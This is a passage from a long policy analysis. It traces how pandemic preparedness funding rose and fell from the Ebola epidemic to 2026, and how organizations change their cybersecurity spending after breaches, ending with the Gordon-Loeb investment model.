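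By early 2018 this work seemed about to collapse. CDC had about a year and a half left to spend its emergency money and no promise of more. It was preparing to scale back in 39 of 49 countries, according to Bangor Daily News' *CDC to cut global disease outbreak prevention by 80 percent* (2018). An article in Government Executive (2018) warned that CDC would have to withdraw 80% of its staff from 35 countries and break its ties with their health ministries. The White House's budget proposal for 2019 would have cut funding for the Agenda to $59 million, Scientific American reported. It would also have ended USAID's global health security funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Health Assistance*.

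The cuts did not happen, though several politicians and news organizations claimed in early 2020 that they had. FactCheck.org corrected them in *False Claim About CDC's Global Anti-Pandemic Work* (2020). Congress had raised CDC's regular budget for global health protection from $58 million in fiscal 2017 to about $108 million in 2018 and 2019, and to $183 million in 2020, including $125 million specifically for global health security. The expiring emergency money had averaged $119 million a year over five years, so Congress had replaced it almost exactly. Congress approved the 2020 funding in December 2019, before the world knew about COVID-19.

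CDC's funding, at least, did not fall back to its earlier level after the Ebola emergency. Total US funding for global health security did fall from its 2015 peak of $1.34 billion, but most of that money was for an emergency that had ended. KFF's *The U.S. Government and Global Health Security* puts the usual level before COVID-19 at $400 million to $500 million a year, and attributes the spikes almost entirely to particular outbreaks. Public warnings of a sharp drop in funding may have helped to prevent one. If so, predictions of neglect can be useful even when they turn out to be wrong. A forecast of neglect made in 2018 would still have been a poor guide to the budget two years later.

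### Three new ways to pay for outbreaks

Brookings names three international funds that grew out of the Ebola epidemic. They had different jobs, and they worked very unevenly.

Of the three funds, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) has the strongest claim to have turned attention into lasting capacity. CEPI pays for vaccines against diseases that offer companies little profit. It began in January 2017 with $460 million from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust. It aimed to take vaccines through early human trials before an outbreak, the stage at which Houston's SARS vaccine had stalled for lack of money. Its first targets were MERS, Lassa fever and Nipah virus. Paul Barnsley, an analyst at the research group Policy Cures Research, found that CEPI's first payments drove a 30% rise in funding for Lassa research in 2018, when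 money for most lesser-known dangerous diseases was falling. CEPI also supported a MERS vaccine at Oxford University, whose scientists later used the same method against COVID-19. By January 2020 CEPI had staff, contracts and cash, and it was funding COVID-19 vaccines within two weeks of the virus's genome being published.

WHO's member states created the Contingency Fund for Emergencies in 2015 so that the organization could send people and supplies before donors answered an appeal. When Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in May 2018, WHO released $1 million from the fund the same day. The outbreak ended in July after 33 deaths. A new vaccine and experienced Congolese health workers also helped end it, so the fund's effect is hard to isolate. The fund was always small, and in its first two years donors gave less than half of the $100 million target set by member states. Each outbreak drains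 the fund, and WHO must then ask donors to refill it.

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which bank president Jim Yong Kim had promoted, was mainly insurance. In 2017 investors bought $320 million of bonds, and further contracts brought the coverage to $425 million. Donors paid the investors high interest. If an outbreak met certain conditions, the investors would lose some of their money and the bank would pass it to poor countries. A payout for Ebola required at least 250 deaths, including at least 20 in a second country.

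In August 2018 another Ebola outbreak began in eastern Congo. It killed nearly 2,300 people over almost two years, all of them in Congo except for a few in Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing. A smaller cash fund within the facility, which was not subject to the insurance's conditions, gave Congo about $61 million.

In the bank's defense, it had designed the insurance for epidemics that crossed borders, and it had estimated that the facility could have provided $100 million by July 2014 if it had existed during the West African epidemic. Investors also need a condition that nobody can dispute, such as the number of deaths in each country. But under this rule, countries could not get money to contain an outbreak until it had become large. For coronaviruses, the conditions also included a twelve-week wait. The insurance eventually paid $196 million for COVID-19 in April 2020, which the bank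 divided among 64 countries, or about $3 million each. The bank did not renew the scheme.

### PREDICT and the White House office

Two US decisions in 2018 and 2019 later became popular examples of neglect, and both are more ambiguous than they first appear.

USAID started PREDICT in 2009 to find animal viruses that might infect people. Over ten years the program spent about $200 million, worked in more than 30 countries, trained thousands of people and identified more than 900 new viruses. Its funding ended in September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed an unusual pneumonia. USAID officials said the program had reached the end of its second five-year term and they were planning a successor. Dennis Carroll, who had designed PREDICT, blamed its end on cautious managers. The successor began in late 2020. In the meantime, USAID gave PREDICT about $2 million to help countries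 respond to COVID-19.

How much protection was lost during the gap depends on whether this kind of search works. The virologist Edward Holmes and two colleagues argued in 2018 that cataloging animal viruses cannot predict the next pandemic, because so many exist and so few ever spread among people. They wanted the money spent on watching for infections in people. PREDICT did not warn anyone about the virus that causes COVID-19. Its laboratories and trained staff were useful either way, since they could test for a new disease as well as look for one. A year without funding puts such teams at risk.

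The second decision came in May 2018, when John Bolton, President Trump's new national security adviser, merged the National Security Council's directorate for global health security and biodefense with others that dealt with weapons of mass destruction. The council's staff coordinates foreign and security policy for the president, and the Obama administration had added the directorate after the Ebola epidemic. The directorate's head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left and nobody took over his role.

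Beth Cameron, who had first led the directorate, argued in 2020 that closing it had slowed the response to COVID-19. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate, replied that its biodefense experts had stayed and that combining overlapping teams had made the work stronger. PolitiFact rated "Half True" Michael Bloomberg's claim that Trump had fired the pandemic specialists and defunded CDC, partly because Congress had restored and even increased the funding that Trump tried to cut. Cameron and Morrison disagreed more about the effect of the change than about what had happened. The expertise may well have remained, but the White House no longer had a senior official whose only job was to press for pandemic preparedness. No one can know how the response in early 2020 would have differed if Ziemer had still been in his post.

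The episode does show how easily such a post can disappear. Taiwan's command center and Canada's public health agency were institutions with their own budgets, but a president's adviser could rearrange the White House staff without asking Congress. That is one reason Congress later wrote a pandemic office into law.

### Research money follows the last outbreak

Research funding followed the news more closely than CDC's budget did. In Barnsley's figures, which cover 2014 to 2018, worldwide spending on Ebola research more than tripled between 2014 and 2015, then fell by about $125 million in each of the next two years. Spending on Zika research rose from $6 million in 2015 to $170 million in 2016 and $243 million in 2017, then dropped sharply as that outbreak faded. Ebola funding rebounded in 2018, when the disease returned to Congo.

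About 80% of the money for basic research on emerging diseases over the five years went to Ebola and Zika. Coronavirus research lost funding in 2018, as memories of SARS and MERS faded. Barnsley suspects that the focus on the two viruses drew some funding away from other diseases. This is plausible but hard to prove, because some of the money would not have existed without the two outbreaks.

Spending declined partly because large trials, which are expensive, could not be run. As with SARS, researchers could not test whether a vaccine worked once too few people were catching the disease. Johnson & Johnson began an Ebola vaccine trial in July 2015 and planned to finish one part in November 2016, but as cases became rare it had to keep postponing the end, which came in July 2019.

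The same difficulty limits what extra time can achieve. In ten more quiet years, researchers could have completed safety trials, manufactured a supply and agreed on a trial plan, but they could not have proved in an ordinary trial that an Ebola vaccine protects people. With the preparation done, they could have started testing for protection in the first weeks of an outbreak.

### An old vaccine and a polio program

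The first licensed Ebola vaccine nearly met the same fate as Houston's SARS vaccine. Canadian government scientists reported in 2005 that it protected monkeys, but it still hadn't entered a human trial when the West African epidemic began. In 2015 researchers in Guinea vaccinated the contacts of Ebola patients and the contacts of those contacts. Among the people they vaccinated immediately, nobody developed the disease ten or more days after vaccination.

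By then the epidemic was nearly over, and work on the vaccine could easily have stopped again. But in 2016 Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, agreed to pay the manufacturer, Merck, $5 million to seek a license and keep 300,000 doses ready. Health workers gave the vaccine to more than 300,000 people in the Congo outbreak that began in 2018. European and American regulators approved it in late 2019, and an international stockpile followed in 2021. The epidemic had produced a protection that still worked years later, but this depended on a vaccine that scientists had already designed, an outbreak long enough for a trial, and a buyer still willing to pay after the cases stopped.

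When Ebola reached Nigeria, the country already had an emergency operations center, which it had run since 2012 to fight polio, with help from the Gates Foundation. A sick traveler from Liberia landed in Lagos, a city of some 20 million people, on July 20, 2014. The government put the center's deputy manager in charge of the Ebola response and brought in doctors whom the polio program had trained to investigate outbreaks. Health workers made about 18,500 visits to check on nearly 900 contacts. Twenty people caught the disease and eight died, and WHO declared the country free of Ebola on October 20.

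Polio funding had kept those skills in daily use, so Nigeria already had a team when the traveler arrived. But it also made the country's outbreak defenses depend on a campaign that was meant to end. The international polio program began planning cuts to its support for African countries well before the continent eliminated wild polio in 2020, and those countries' governments had to find other ways to pay the same staff.

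## COVID-19 and what remained of its preparedness money by 2026

COVID-19 is the hardest test of whether a disaster can produce lasting protection, because no government could overlook it. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, links it to more than 20 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023 and more than $10 trillion in economic losses, according to Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness* (2026). It killed more than a million people in the United States, whereas SARS killed nobody there, which could explain why American spending after SARS was weak.

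### Money for the emergency and money for the next one

Governments spent nearly all of their COVID-19 money on the emergency itself. The US Congress alone approved about $4.6 trillion, most of it to support households, businesses and state budgets. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle*, by Fan, Kim and colleagues, estimates that $91.6 billion went to global health support for COVID-19 from 2020 to 2023, primarily for response. It puts investment in preparedness at around $10 billion a year. That annual figure exceeds the $6.5 billion in preparedness aid that researchers counted over three decades, presumably because it includes what governments spend at home.

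The two kinds of money are hard to separate. A gene sequencer that a health department buys to track COVID-19 variants can later identify a new flu virus, if there is still a technician to run it.

### The American plan

In September 2021 the Biden administration published a plan to rebuild US pandemic defenses for $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. The largest share, $24.2 billion, was for vaccines, and one aim was to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. The White House asked Congress for a first $15 billion in the large social spending bill that Democrats were writing. The House reduced the amount, and the bill died in the Senate that winter. The smaller law that replaced it in August 2022 contained no money for the plan.

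The administration had already made a larger request in March 2022, for $88.2 billion over five years, including $81.7 billion for HHS. It asked for mandatory funding, which agencies would have received without a new vote each year, avoiding the usual difficulty of persuading Congress to keep paying in a quiet year. Congress approved none of it. The following year the administration asked for $20 billion and did not get that either.

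Attention had faded before the emergency was over. In March 2022, when COVID-19 was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day, House leaders removed $15.6 billion for tests, treatments and vaccines from a spending bill. Republicans had insisted on paying for it with unspent relief money, and Democrats objected when they learned that some of that money had already been promised to their states. A dispute over unspent Ebola funds had delayed the Zika appropriation in much the same way. In June 2023, as part of a deal to raise the federal debt limit, Congress took back about $27 billion in unspent COVID-19 money.

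Congress was more willing to approve cheaper measures. In December 2022 it wrote a White House pandemic office into law and gave the health agencies moderate increases in their regular budgets. Some of those increases lasted. CDC's budget rose from about $7.3 billion in 2019 to about $9.1 billion in 2026. The national stockpile's budget rose from $610 million to $750 million over the same years; the 2026 figure comes from *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, an article by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center. Consumer prices, however, rose by more than a quarter in those seven years, so both budgets buy about what they bought before the pandemic. The budget of the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies, grew more, from at most $1.3 billion in 2019 to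 $1.8 billion in 2026.

The administration paid for some of the more ambitious work with money left over from the COVID-19 response. In 2022 it committed $577 million to a group of research centers looking for antiviral drugs, and in 2023 it started Project NextGen, with an initial $5 billion, to develop better vaccines and treatments. About $3 billion of relief money went to state and local health departments to hire and keep staff over five years. Using leftover money allowed the administration to start this work without another fight in Congress, but it also meant a later administration could describe the programs as spending on a pandemic that had ended.

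### The gap abroad

In 2022 the World Bank and WHO estimated that adequate preparedness would cost $31.1 billion a year worldwide, and that $10.5 billion of this would have to come from new international funding. An expert panel advising the G20 governments called for a larger increase of $75 billion over five years, according to Think Global Health.

The main new institution for closing the gap is the Pandemic Fund, which opened at the World Bank in late 2022 and gives poorer countries grants for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. It initially raised about $2 billion, and in 2024 it asked donors for another $2 billion. By the end of October, donors had pledged nearly half of that, though some pledges depended on future votes in Congress. Even if donors had paid every pledge in full, two years of fundraising would have covered less than a third of one year's gap.

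The Fund gives countries grants before an outbreak, whereas the World Bank's earlier pandemic insurance paid out only after enough people had died. By early 2025 the Fund had awarded $885 million for projects in 75 countries. It reported that its grants had attracted several times as much from governments and other lenders, though some of that money might have gone to the same work anyway. The grants can start a laboratory network, but they last only a few years, after which the country has to pay the staff.

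The other large international project was a treaty. WHO's members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate one and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It is not yet in force because they postponed its most disputed part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. The annex would set the terms on which countries hand over samples and genetic sequences of dangerous microbes and receive vaccines, tests and drugs in return. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

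Developing countries remember waiting for COVID-19 vaccines while rich countries bought more than they could use. They want companies that use pathogen sequences to sign enforceable contracts. Developed countries want researchers to be able to use the data anonymously, and Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains the objection that nobody could then hold a company to its obligations. Supporters of open access argue that scientists began designing COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome, and that paperwork could have delayed them.

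The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and met again in July, September and November. In September some delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. In November Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). On November 13 the members again promised to finish, this time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, so it is unlikely to bind anyone until at least seven years after the pandemic began.

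World leaders also met at the United Nations in September 2026 to discuss pandemic preparedness. The UN's draft declaration, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), recognized progress since 2023 but stated that the world was "still insufficiently prepared". The United Kingdom pledged up to £100 million in new money for CEPI, the vaccine coalition that grew out of the West African Ebola epidemic.

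### What the government ended in 2025

American preparedness declined much faster after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. In late March HHS told state and local health departments that it was ending about $11.4 billion in COVID-19 grants because the pandemic was over. That was a fair argument about money for mass testing, but health departments were also using the grants, with CDC's permission, for laboratories, data systems and staff who worked on other diseases. Dallas County canceled more than 50 vaccination clinics while measles was spreading in Texas. Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia sued, and a federal judge blocked the cuts only for them.

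These withdrawals broke the five-link chain at an unusual point, after Congress had voted the money, CDC had awarded it, and health departments had hired people relying on it. An emergency appropriation normally runs out on a date known in advance, but this one stopped without notice.

In August 2025 HHS canceled 22 research contracts, worth nearly $500 million, for vaccines that use messenger RNA (mRNA), the technology behind the first successful COVID-19 vaccines. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that he was following the science and that mRNA did not work well against respiratory diseases, according to The Straits Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?*. But the mRNA vaccines proved the most effective ones against COVID-19, which is a respiratory disease. The technology's main attraction in a pandemic is speed, because manufacturers can make mRNA vaccines faster than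 traditional ones and, in theory, adapt them to a new virus by changing the genetic code they carry.

In 2025 the administration also ended National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding for the antiviral centers and for the Centers for Research in Emerging Infectious Diseases, a network that NIH started in 2020, during Trump's first term, to study animal microbes that might infect people. It ended several vaccine awards under Project NextGen too, and moved $500 million from that program to Generation Gold Standard, an effort to develop vaccines that each protect against many strains of flu or coronavirus. Vaccine researchers have wanted such vaccines for decades, but they complain that the method the government chose does not look especially promising, according to The Straits Times.

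| Program | Money | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House pandemic office, opened 2023 | Small staff budget | Vacant |
| COVID-19 grants to states and localities | About $11.4 billion withdrawn | Protected by a court in the places that sued |
| Antiviral drug centers, started 2022 | $577 million committed | Funding ended in 2025 |
| Project NextGen, started 2023 | $5 billion initially | Several awards ended, $500 million moved to other vaccines |
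| mRNA vaccine contracts | Nearly $500 million | 22 canceled |
| BARDA | $1.8 billion in 2026 | Funded |
| National stockpile | $750 million in 2026 | Funded |
| CDC | About $9.1 billion in 2026 | Funded, with about 28% fewer staff |

Most of the programs that lost their money had depended on COVID-19 funds. Programs with a line in the regular budget kept it, although an agency can have a budget and still have too few staff to use it.

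The White House pandemic office shows the risk of relying on legal status. After John Bolton merged the first Trump administration's pandemic team with others in 2018, Congress put an office in statute to prevent a repeat. President Trump could not abolish it alone, so he left it empty. Gerald Parker, who led the separate biosecurity team at the National Security Council, resigned in mid-2025 and has no successor. The Straits Times concludes that no designated team now coordinates pandemic readiness across the government.

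### A full budget and an emptier agency

The amount Congress appropriates can be a poor guide to preparedness, as the case of CDC shows. The administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut the agency's funding by about $5 billion, according to Trust for America's Health (2025), but Congress kept it almost level with the year before. Someone who looked only at appropriations would conclude that the agency was unharmed.

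But by May 2026 CDC had about 3,600 fewer workers, or roughly 28%, than at the end of September 2024, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). That implies a drop from nearly 13,000 to a little over 9,000. The union at CDC's headquarters puts the loss at about 3,000 people, or a quarter of the staff, and says that they included many experienced scientists. Some were laid off and others left voluntarily. A series of acting directors has led the agency since August 2025, when Kennedy fired the only director the Senate had confirmed in Trump's second term.

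CDC's staff matter because much of the agency's budget goes to states and cities. Its employees award the grants, answer technical questions and help investigate outbreaks that a small health department cannot handle. When they leave, money arrives late or without the expertise that made it useful. Michelle Taylor, Baltimore's health commissioner, told Trust for America's Health that health commissioners no longer assume a sum in a federal funding document will stay there. A commissioner who doubts the money will hesitate to hire an epidemiologist with it, so the uncertainty reduces capacity even where all the money eventually arrives.

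Trust for America's Health lobbies for public health funding, and it wants at least $11.58 billion for CDC in 2027. A head count also doesn't measure performance. An agency could lose a quarter of its staff and still detect outbreaks quickly if the people who left mainly did other work, and much of CDC's work has nothing to do with pandemics. But laboratory skill and knowledge of how a particular state's health department works take years to acquire, so replacing those people would take much longer than restoring the budget, which Congress can do in one vote.

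### The case that readiness survived

White House spokesman Kush Desai disputes that the country's capacity has fallen. He pointed to the response to the 2026 Ebola outbreak, in which the government sent money and supplies, flew Americans out of the region and restricted travel. The administration withdrew from WHO in January 2026, accusing it of mishandling COVID-19 and yielding to political influence. Under its own strategy for disease abroad, the administration intends to require other countries to report outbreaks directly to the United States within one day of detecting them. Public health experts doubt that poor countries can do this.

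Congress has resisted many of the cuts. For 2026 it approved $9.42 billion for global health through the State Department's budget, $5.7 billion more than Trump had requested, according to Health Policy Watch, but about a quarter less than the $12.4 billion in each of the two previous years. Congress also tried to stop the administration from quietly moving or withholding funds. According to KFF, a section of the 2026 health spending law requires the administration to give each program the amount listed in an accompanying table.

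BARDA still has contracts with vaccine and drug makers, and the stockpile still has a budget to replace what expires. CDC's main divisions still exist, and the agency made broad changes to its emergency response and laboratories after inviting outsiders to criticize its handling of COVID-19. Michael Osterholm, the epidemiologist who directs CIDRAP, praises that review in an otherwise bleak CIDRAP commentary, *The pandemic debate the US isn't having*. Abroad, countries have built centers for disease surveillance, pathogen sharing and local vaccine production. WHO's surveillance hub in Berlin, for example, has been running since 2021.

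In July 2026 the administration's own preparedness agencies published an estimate that they could usefully spend $53.3 billion from 2027 to 2029, while flat funding would give them about $20 billion. Under the estimate, BARDA's budget alone would rise from $1.8 billion to $13.7 billion in the first year. Such estimates tend to be high because they reflect professional judgment and do not have to fit within a national budget. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supply chains at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the estimate lacked a cohesive plan of action.

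The president's actual budget request for 2027, by contrast, would cut total funding for functions that have traditionally belonged to CDC and a sister agency by about $2.86 billion, or 31%. It would maintain or increase funding for some work, including parts of infectious disease surveillance and global health. Trust for America's Health notes that state and local preparedness would be among the areas cut.

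### Neglect or reversal

Congress's treatment of the 2021 plan fits the panic-neglect cycle well, because members stopped paying attention. Few argued against better pandemic defenses, but they put other priorities ahead of the request several times, including while the president's own party controlled both chambers. Osterholm complains that Congress never even set up an inquiry like the one that followed the September 11 attacks.

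The events of 2025 are harder to call neglect. Neglected programs usually expire, but Kennedy deliberately canceled the mRNA contracts and gave his reasons. That autumn, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya and his deputy, Matthew Memoli, argued that the established approach to pandemic preparedness had failed, and that making people healthier would prepare the country better than hunting for viruses and developing vaccines against them in advance. Part of their argument has scientific support. Holmes and his colleagues had made a similar criticism of virus hunting in 2018, and people with obesity or diabetes were more likely to die of COVID-19. But a healthier population would still need vaccines, and decades of slow progress against obesity suggest that the population will not become healthier soon.

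This reversal had support among voters, partly because of the pandemic. Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues write in *Responding to Pandemic Risk* that in many societies COVID-19 turned indifference to public health measures into active resistance. In KFF's surveys, 85% of Americans trusted the CDC for information in March 2020, 63% in 2023 and 47% in January 2026. Experts had contradicted one another during the pandemic, and many people thought that closing schools for so long was an overreaction. Attention is the first link in the chain, and there was plenty of it after COVID-19, but much of it was hostile. More attention therefore doesn't always help defenders, though the earlier cases suggest it does.

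Neglect and deliberate reversal need different remedies. Automatic funding and everyday uses help programs survive when nobody is thinking about them, but an administration that opposes a program can still cancel it. Protection against reversal has to come from laws that set how much agencies must spend, courts that enforce those laws, and capacity in states or other countries that one government cannot shut down. Supporters also have to persuade some of their opponents, which is slower than any of these and probably more important.

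Neglect still made the reversal easier. If Congress had paid for the antiviral centers and the state health workers out of base funding, the administration could not have said that they belonged to a finished emergency, and would have had to ask Congress to cut them. Congress refused many such requests for 2026. But regular appropriations paid many of the CDC staff who lost their jobs, which suggests that base funding protects a program's money better than its staff.

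Low risk doesn't explain either problem. Sharma and colleagues cite modeling that puts the chance of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at about 20% over the next decade. Estimates for such rare events are very uncertain, but even a much smaller chance would justify spending more than the world does now.

The 2021 plan needed seven to ten years, so at least one presidential election would come before it was finished. If a government began to harden society during an AI slowdown, the next government might end the work, possibly on purpose.

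### Ebola in 2026

Ebola returned to the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the spring of 2026 and spread to Uganda. By late June it had infected more than 1,000 people and killed 267, according to *Trump seeks more than $1.4bn in Ebola funding from Congress*, a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. No earlier Ebola outbreak had produced as many confirmed cases in its first month. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic. The vaccine that came out of that epidemic targets the more common virus, so the international stockpile was of little use.

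House Appropriations Committee Democrats blamed the administration in *Trump Created the Perfect Storm to Allow for Rapid Spread of Ebola* (2026). The United States had dismantled USAID, whose overseas staff had tracked and treated diseases, and had stopped working with WHO. Experts quoted by The Straits Times thought this had probably hindered the response. It is impossible to say by how much, because an outbreak without a licensed vaccine would have been difficult for any administration. Congo had needed almost two years to end its 2018 outbreak, even with a vaccine and USAID's help.

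Money came quickly once the outbreak was in the news. On June 16 the United States told the other G7 countries that it would provide up to $500 million more, and two days later CDC released $107 million in emergency funding. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Ebola Response Update* (2026), by August 5 the department had announced more than $512 million in direct assistance, including $242 million that day, and a further $350 million in humanitarian aid for the region. Josh Michaud, an analyst at KFF, told Reuters that the United States had spent about $266 million on the entire 2018 to 2020 outbreak. By this measure the government was more generous than in the earlier outbreak, which lends some support to Desai's case.

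In late June, the administration also asked Congress for about $1.4 billion. According to Reuters, $800 million was for the response, including supplies, treatment, contact tracing and a disputed quarantine center in Kenya for exposed Americans. Another $90 million was for diplomatic work and evacuations, and $500 million was for global health security, such as disease surveillance and laboratories. The administration had spent a year cutting such programs. The $500 million resembles the $597 million that Congress gave CDC in 2014, which paid for some of the most durable work of that period.

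The Ebola request was a small part of an $87.6 billion package, mainly for Operation Epic Fury, the military campaign against Iran (Washington Examiner's *White House requests $1.4 billion from Congress to fight Ebola outbreak*). Its prospects therefore depended on whether Congress would keep funding the war, which many Democrats wanted to stop doing. Members of both parties were also annoyed that the administration had been refusing to spend foreign aid they had already approved. As with Zika, unspent money made it harder to get more approved, though this time the White House had withheld it deliberately.

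There was no comparable rise in base funding. The House committee's 2027 health spending bill, released in June during the outbreak, kept the specified global health funding at CDC and NIH flat, according to KFF (2026). Congress then put off the regular budget. On September 1 the House passed a stopgap that continued 2026 spending levels until December 11, because none of the 12 full-year bills was ready (Military Times' *House passes funding bill to avert government shutdown* (2026)). *The Topline* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, summarizes the stopgap's additions, which cover disaster relief, wildfires, food aid for mothers and young children, housing vouchers and preparations for the 2028 Olympics. It mentions no money for Ebola. On November 20 Steptoe reported that budget talks were still deadlocked.

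## Cybersecurity spending after major breaches

An organization that fails to protect its computers usually pays for part of the damage itself, as when a hacked hospital has to rebuild its network. A country that neglects disease surveillance may mostly endanger its neighbors, so self-interest should do more to sustain protection in cybersecurity than in public health. Companies and towns spend more after a breach, but the increases are modest, and the most durable changes usually followed pressure from a court, a regulator or a business partner. The US government has raised budgets or written rules after most of the large attacks since 2015, then let several of those measures lapse.

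### What victims buy after an attack

In May 2019, ransomware, malicious software that locks an organization's files until the victim pays, disabled most of Baltimore's servers. Residents could not pay water bills or complete house sales. The attackers demanded about $76,000 in bitcoin. The city refused, took until September to recover, and spent $10 million restoring its systems.

*Municipal Cyber Risk* (Jensen and Paine, 2023), which uses Baltimore as an example, studied 153 ransomware attacks on US local governments between 2013 and 2020. It matched each victim with a government of the same type and similar size, revenue and debt, then collected information technology (IT) spending from the budgets that towns post online. After an attack, IT's share of the victim's total spending rose by 0.23 percentage points compared with its match. Most towns spend between 1% and 4% of their budgets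 on IT, so the rise amounts to between 6% and 23% of the IT budget.

The increase was concentrated in counties where many residents move in and out, and it was larger in places with more local newspapers. Jensen and Paine conclude that residents and officials had neglected the risk until an attack and its news coverage drew their attention to it. They also cite a 2019 survey in which 67% of local government respondents said their budget was too small to secure the network properly, and only 17% said elected officials were very engaged in the subject. Towns with heavier debts raised their IT spending less after an attack, so attention had less effect where money was short.

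An IT budget also covers new laptops and replacing wrecked machines, so some of the rise probably went to repairs. The study also gives better evidence of an increase than of how long it lasts, because its bond data cover only the two years after an attack. Gallagher found that flood insurance took up to nine years to fall back to its old level.

Jensen and Paine use those bond data to argue that the extra spending worked. The interest rates that investors demanded from the attacked towns fell by 0.12 to 0.17 percentage points over the two years, which would make sense if the towns had become safer borrowers. But *City Hall Has Been Hacked!* (Scherbina, 2024) summarizes a larger study, by Filippo Curti and colleagues, in which borrowing costs rose. After 2,582 data breaches, local governments paid 0.10 to 0.13 percentage points more on new bonds, and their spending rose by up to 5%. Stolen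 data and locked files are different problems, which may explain part of the disagreement. Until someone reconciles the two results, bond prices are weak evidence that towns became safer, though there is stronger evidence that they spent more, since both studies found it.

Companies rarely publish their security budgets, so researchers have looked at hiring. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) uses a register of US breaches and a large database of online job advertisements to compare firms before and after a breach with firms that had not yet suffered one. A breached firm became two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job, and the effect was strongest three months after the announcement. Thefts of paper records had no such effect, which makes it more likely that the computer breaches caused the hiring.

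Breached firms also became about two percentage points more likely to advertise for lawyers and public relations staff, who help a company deal with the consequences of a breach but don't prevent another. When a breach drew heavy news coverage and many online searches, firms responded more strongly and shifted toward security staff. Most breaches get little attention, and the average response is small, at about $62,000 a year in additional wages for security, legal and public relations workers combined.

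The job advertisements show that firms intended to hire, but some of those jobs may have gone unfilled. A firm that does hire a security analyst after a breach takes on a yearly salary, which is how a lasting increase in security spending would begin. Longer studies are needed to show whether these positions survive the next round of cost cutting.

Lee, Kim and Choi, in *Do hospital data breaches affect health information technology investment?*, report a much larger effect on staffing. In 6,751 yearly records from US hospitals between 2017 and 2019, a breach was associated with 66% more employed IT staff and 57% more outsourced staff. The study found no association with IT operating or capital expenses, which is hard to reconcile with such large staffing increases. Breached hospitals were also about twice as large as the others before the study matched hospitals on size and finances, and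 some of that difference may have remained. It is safer to conclude only that breached hospitals employed more IT workers, by an amount this method cannot determine.

Shaikh and Siponen (2023), in *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance*, studied 722 British firms and found that costlier breaches were more likely to lead to higher security investment, especially when an outsider, such as a customer or the police, discovered the breach. Managers can dismiss a small breach as bad luck if their own staff caught it, but that is harder when an outsider has told them that their data are for sale.

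### Whether spending after a breach works

The best-known comparison of money spent before and after a failure comes from healthcare. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, followed 2,386 US healthcare organizations from 2005 to 2009. They counted an investment as proactive if the organization made it before suffering a breach and reactive if it came afterward. They then used a hazard model, which estimates how each additional unit of investment changes the rate of failure at any moment.

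When investments are measured by their estimated price, the hazard ratio for proactive investment is 0.960, so each additional unit is associated with a 4% lower rate of failure. For reactive investment it is 0.998, which is indistinguishable from no effect. In *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson concluded that hospitals should "stop chasing the past". A hospital reacting to a breach may close only the gap used in that breach, while other intruders look for different ones.

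Careful hospitals may also differ from careless ones in ways that spending figures don't capture. Kwon and Johnson corrected for this self-selection, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Their data are also old, from a time when lost and stolen equipment caused many healthcare breaches and ransomware was not yet a common threat to hospitals. The result still matters to the argument for slowing AI because a slowdown is supposed to give defenders time to invest before the harm. If Kwon and Johnson are right, money spent during that time would protect more than the same amount spent after a disaster.

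Kwon and Johnson found that the benefit of additional proactive investment almost disappeared where organizations were under legal pressure, with the combined hazard ratio rising to about 0.99. They infer that voluntary investments work better, perhaps because managers under a mandate try to satisfy the rule instead of studying their own weaknesses. But in the same model, legal pressure itself was associated with a far lower failure rate. Regulation may already have achieved much of what voluntary spending would have, which could explain why additional investment helped so little.

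### The Gordon-Loeb model

Spending more after a breach does not prove that an organization was spending too little before. In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a company should rationally spend on cybersecurity, and it remains the standard starting point. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (Maréchal, Mermoud and colleagues, 2024) reviews the work that followed.

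The model begins with v, the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing more on security, and L, what the breach would cost the company. The expected loss is v × L. Spending an amount z lowers the probability of a breach to S(z, v), so the expected net benefit of the spending is:

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a company should keep spending on security until another dollar reduces its expected loss by only one dollar. They assumed that each additional dollar buys less protection than the one before and that no amount of money eliminates the risk. For the two types of breach probability function they examined, the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected without that spending.

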